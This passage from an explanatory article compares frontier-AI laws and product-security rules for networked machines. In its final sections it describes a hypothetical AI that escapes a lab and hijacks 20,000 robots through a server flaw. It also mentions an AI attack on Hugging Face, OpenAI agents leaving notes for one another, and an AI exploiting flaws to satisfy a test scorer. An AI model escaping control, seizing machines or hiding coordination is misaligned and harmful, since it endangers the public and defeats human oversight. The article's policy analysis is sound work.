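Legislators have borrowed from the companies' priorities. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May showing how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

That code names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All four also appear in some form in Google DeepMind's framework. Networked machines are again not listed as a risk.

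SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering networked machines. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The incident can involve a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder or assault if a person did it. This applies whether the model uses a laboratory or 10,000 delivery robots. But the duties fall on companies that train very large models, so the law would not cover a simple program that crashed a fleet.

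Congress has also been debating a federal law. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and his first examples of danger were cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi objected that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law. If that happened, a definition as broad as California's could disappear.

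### Rules for the machines

Product regulators, by contrast, want a machine to be safe no matter who attacks it, and they mostly don't ask how intelligent the attacker is.

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products that connect to a device or network, but not cars | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Sell nothing with known exploitable flaws, supply security updates, give warning of attacks within 24 hours |
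| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including industrial robots, but not cars or weapons | From 20 January 2027 | Make sure that network connections and foreseeable attacks don't make the machine dangerous |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Passenger vehicles | Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 | Use no covered parts or software with specified links to China or Russia, and file declarations of compliance |

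The Cyber Resilience Act would have helped with DJI's Romo vacuum cleaners. It covers the manufacturer's servers if the product needs them to work, and it requires protection against unauthorised access, which DJI's server lacked. Manufacturers normally have to supply security updates for at least five years, and the largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most products, though, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. DJI's vacuum already held three security certifications, so a self-assessment might not have changed much.

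The Act excludes cars because the EU regulates them separately. Since July 2024, the manufacturer of every new car sold there has needed an approved system for managing cyber risks.

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, deals more directly with robots that learn. It bars a machine whose behaviour evolves from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule makes sense for a robot arm behind a fence but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose humanoid. RAND's similar advice to limit a machine's functions has the same problem.

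The US Department of Commerce wrote the connected-vehicle rule to address threats from foreign governments. The rule reduces the chance that Beijing could order a supplier to send a malicious update, which is one of the dangers RAND describes. It doesn't require the remaining software to be secure. The Jeep that the researchers hijacked in 2015 was an American brand with no Chinese manufacturer involved, and the rule wouldn't block a flaw like that one. It also doesn't cover robots, even though Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots.

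Armed drones built for the military are outside these product rules, and the talks in Geneva have produced nothing binding to take their place.

The machine rules have fixed dates, fines and inspectors, while much of the law on frontier AI requires companies to write a policy and follow it. This difference mostly reflects which harms came first, so it doesn't show that officials consider machines the greater danger. Factory machinery has been injuring people for two centuries, and governments had product regulators long before anybody trained a large language model.

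### Who would handle an escaped AI with a fleet

Suppose an AI escapes from a laboratory in California, finds an unknown flaw in a manufacturer's server, and takes over 20,000 robots in Europe. The AI company would have had to assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and evade control, but not to find out which fleets it could reach. The manufacturer would have had to remove every flaw it knew about, which would not have included this one.

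Once the attack began, the manufacturer would have 24 hours from learning of it to warn European cybersecurity authorities. The AI company would have up to 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives were in immediate danger. Neither law requires officials who receive one report to look for the other. European officials might see an ordinary robot hijacking and Californian officials an ordinary AI escape, without either realizing that they were the same event. In the attack on Hugging Face, where the AI company and the target were both software companies, California and OpenAI still disagree about who noticed it first.

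The European definitions assume a human attacker. A manufacturer must report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it, and lawyers could dispute whether an AI trying to satisfy a test scorer is malicious. The manufacturer would still have to report a takeover that did serious damage as a severe incident, so this gap mostly affects early warnings, such as the notes OpenAI's agents left for one another for months.

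The division arguably does little harm. A server that keeps out every intruder also keeps out an AI, and the specialists who inspect robots can find a missing ownership check without a theory of superintelligence. The Machinery Regulation may even become stricter without being amended. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts", and since OpenAI's announcement about Astra, a manufacturer could hardly claim that attacks by such a model were unforeseeable.

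That only works if manufacturers can find out what such an attack looks like. An AI company that tests its model against banks and power networks could also test it against the servers of a few large robot and car manufacturers, with their permission, and tell them what it found. The manufacturers could then tell the AI company how many machines each server controls and what those machines can lift, carry or run over. The AI company would learn how much harm a break-in could do, and the manufacturers would learn how skilled an intruder they should prepare for. The frameworks and machine rules described here don't require either side to ask the other for this information.
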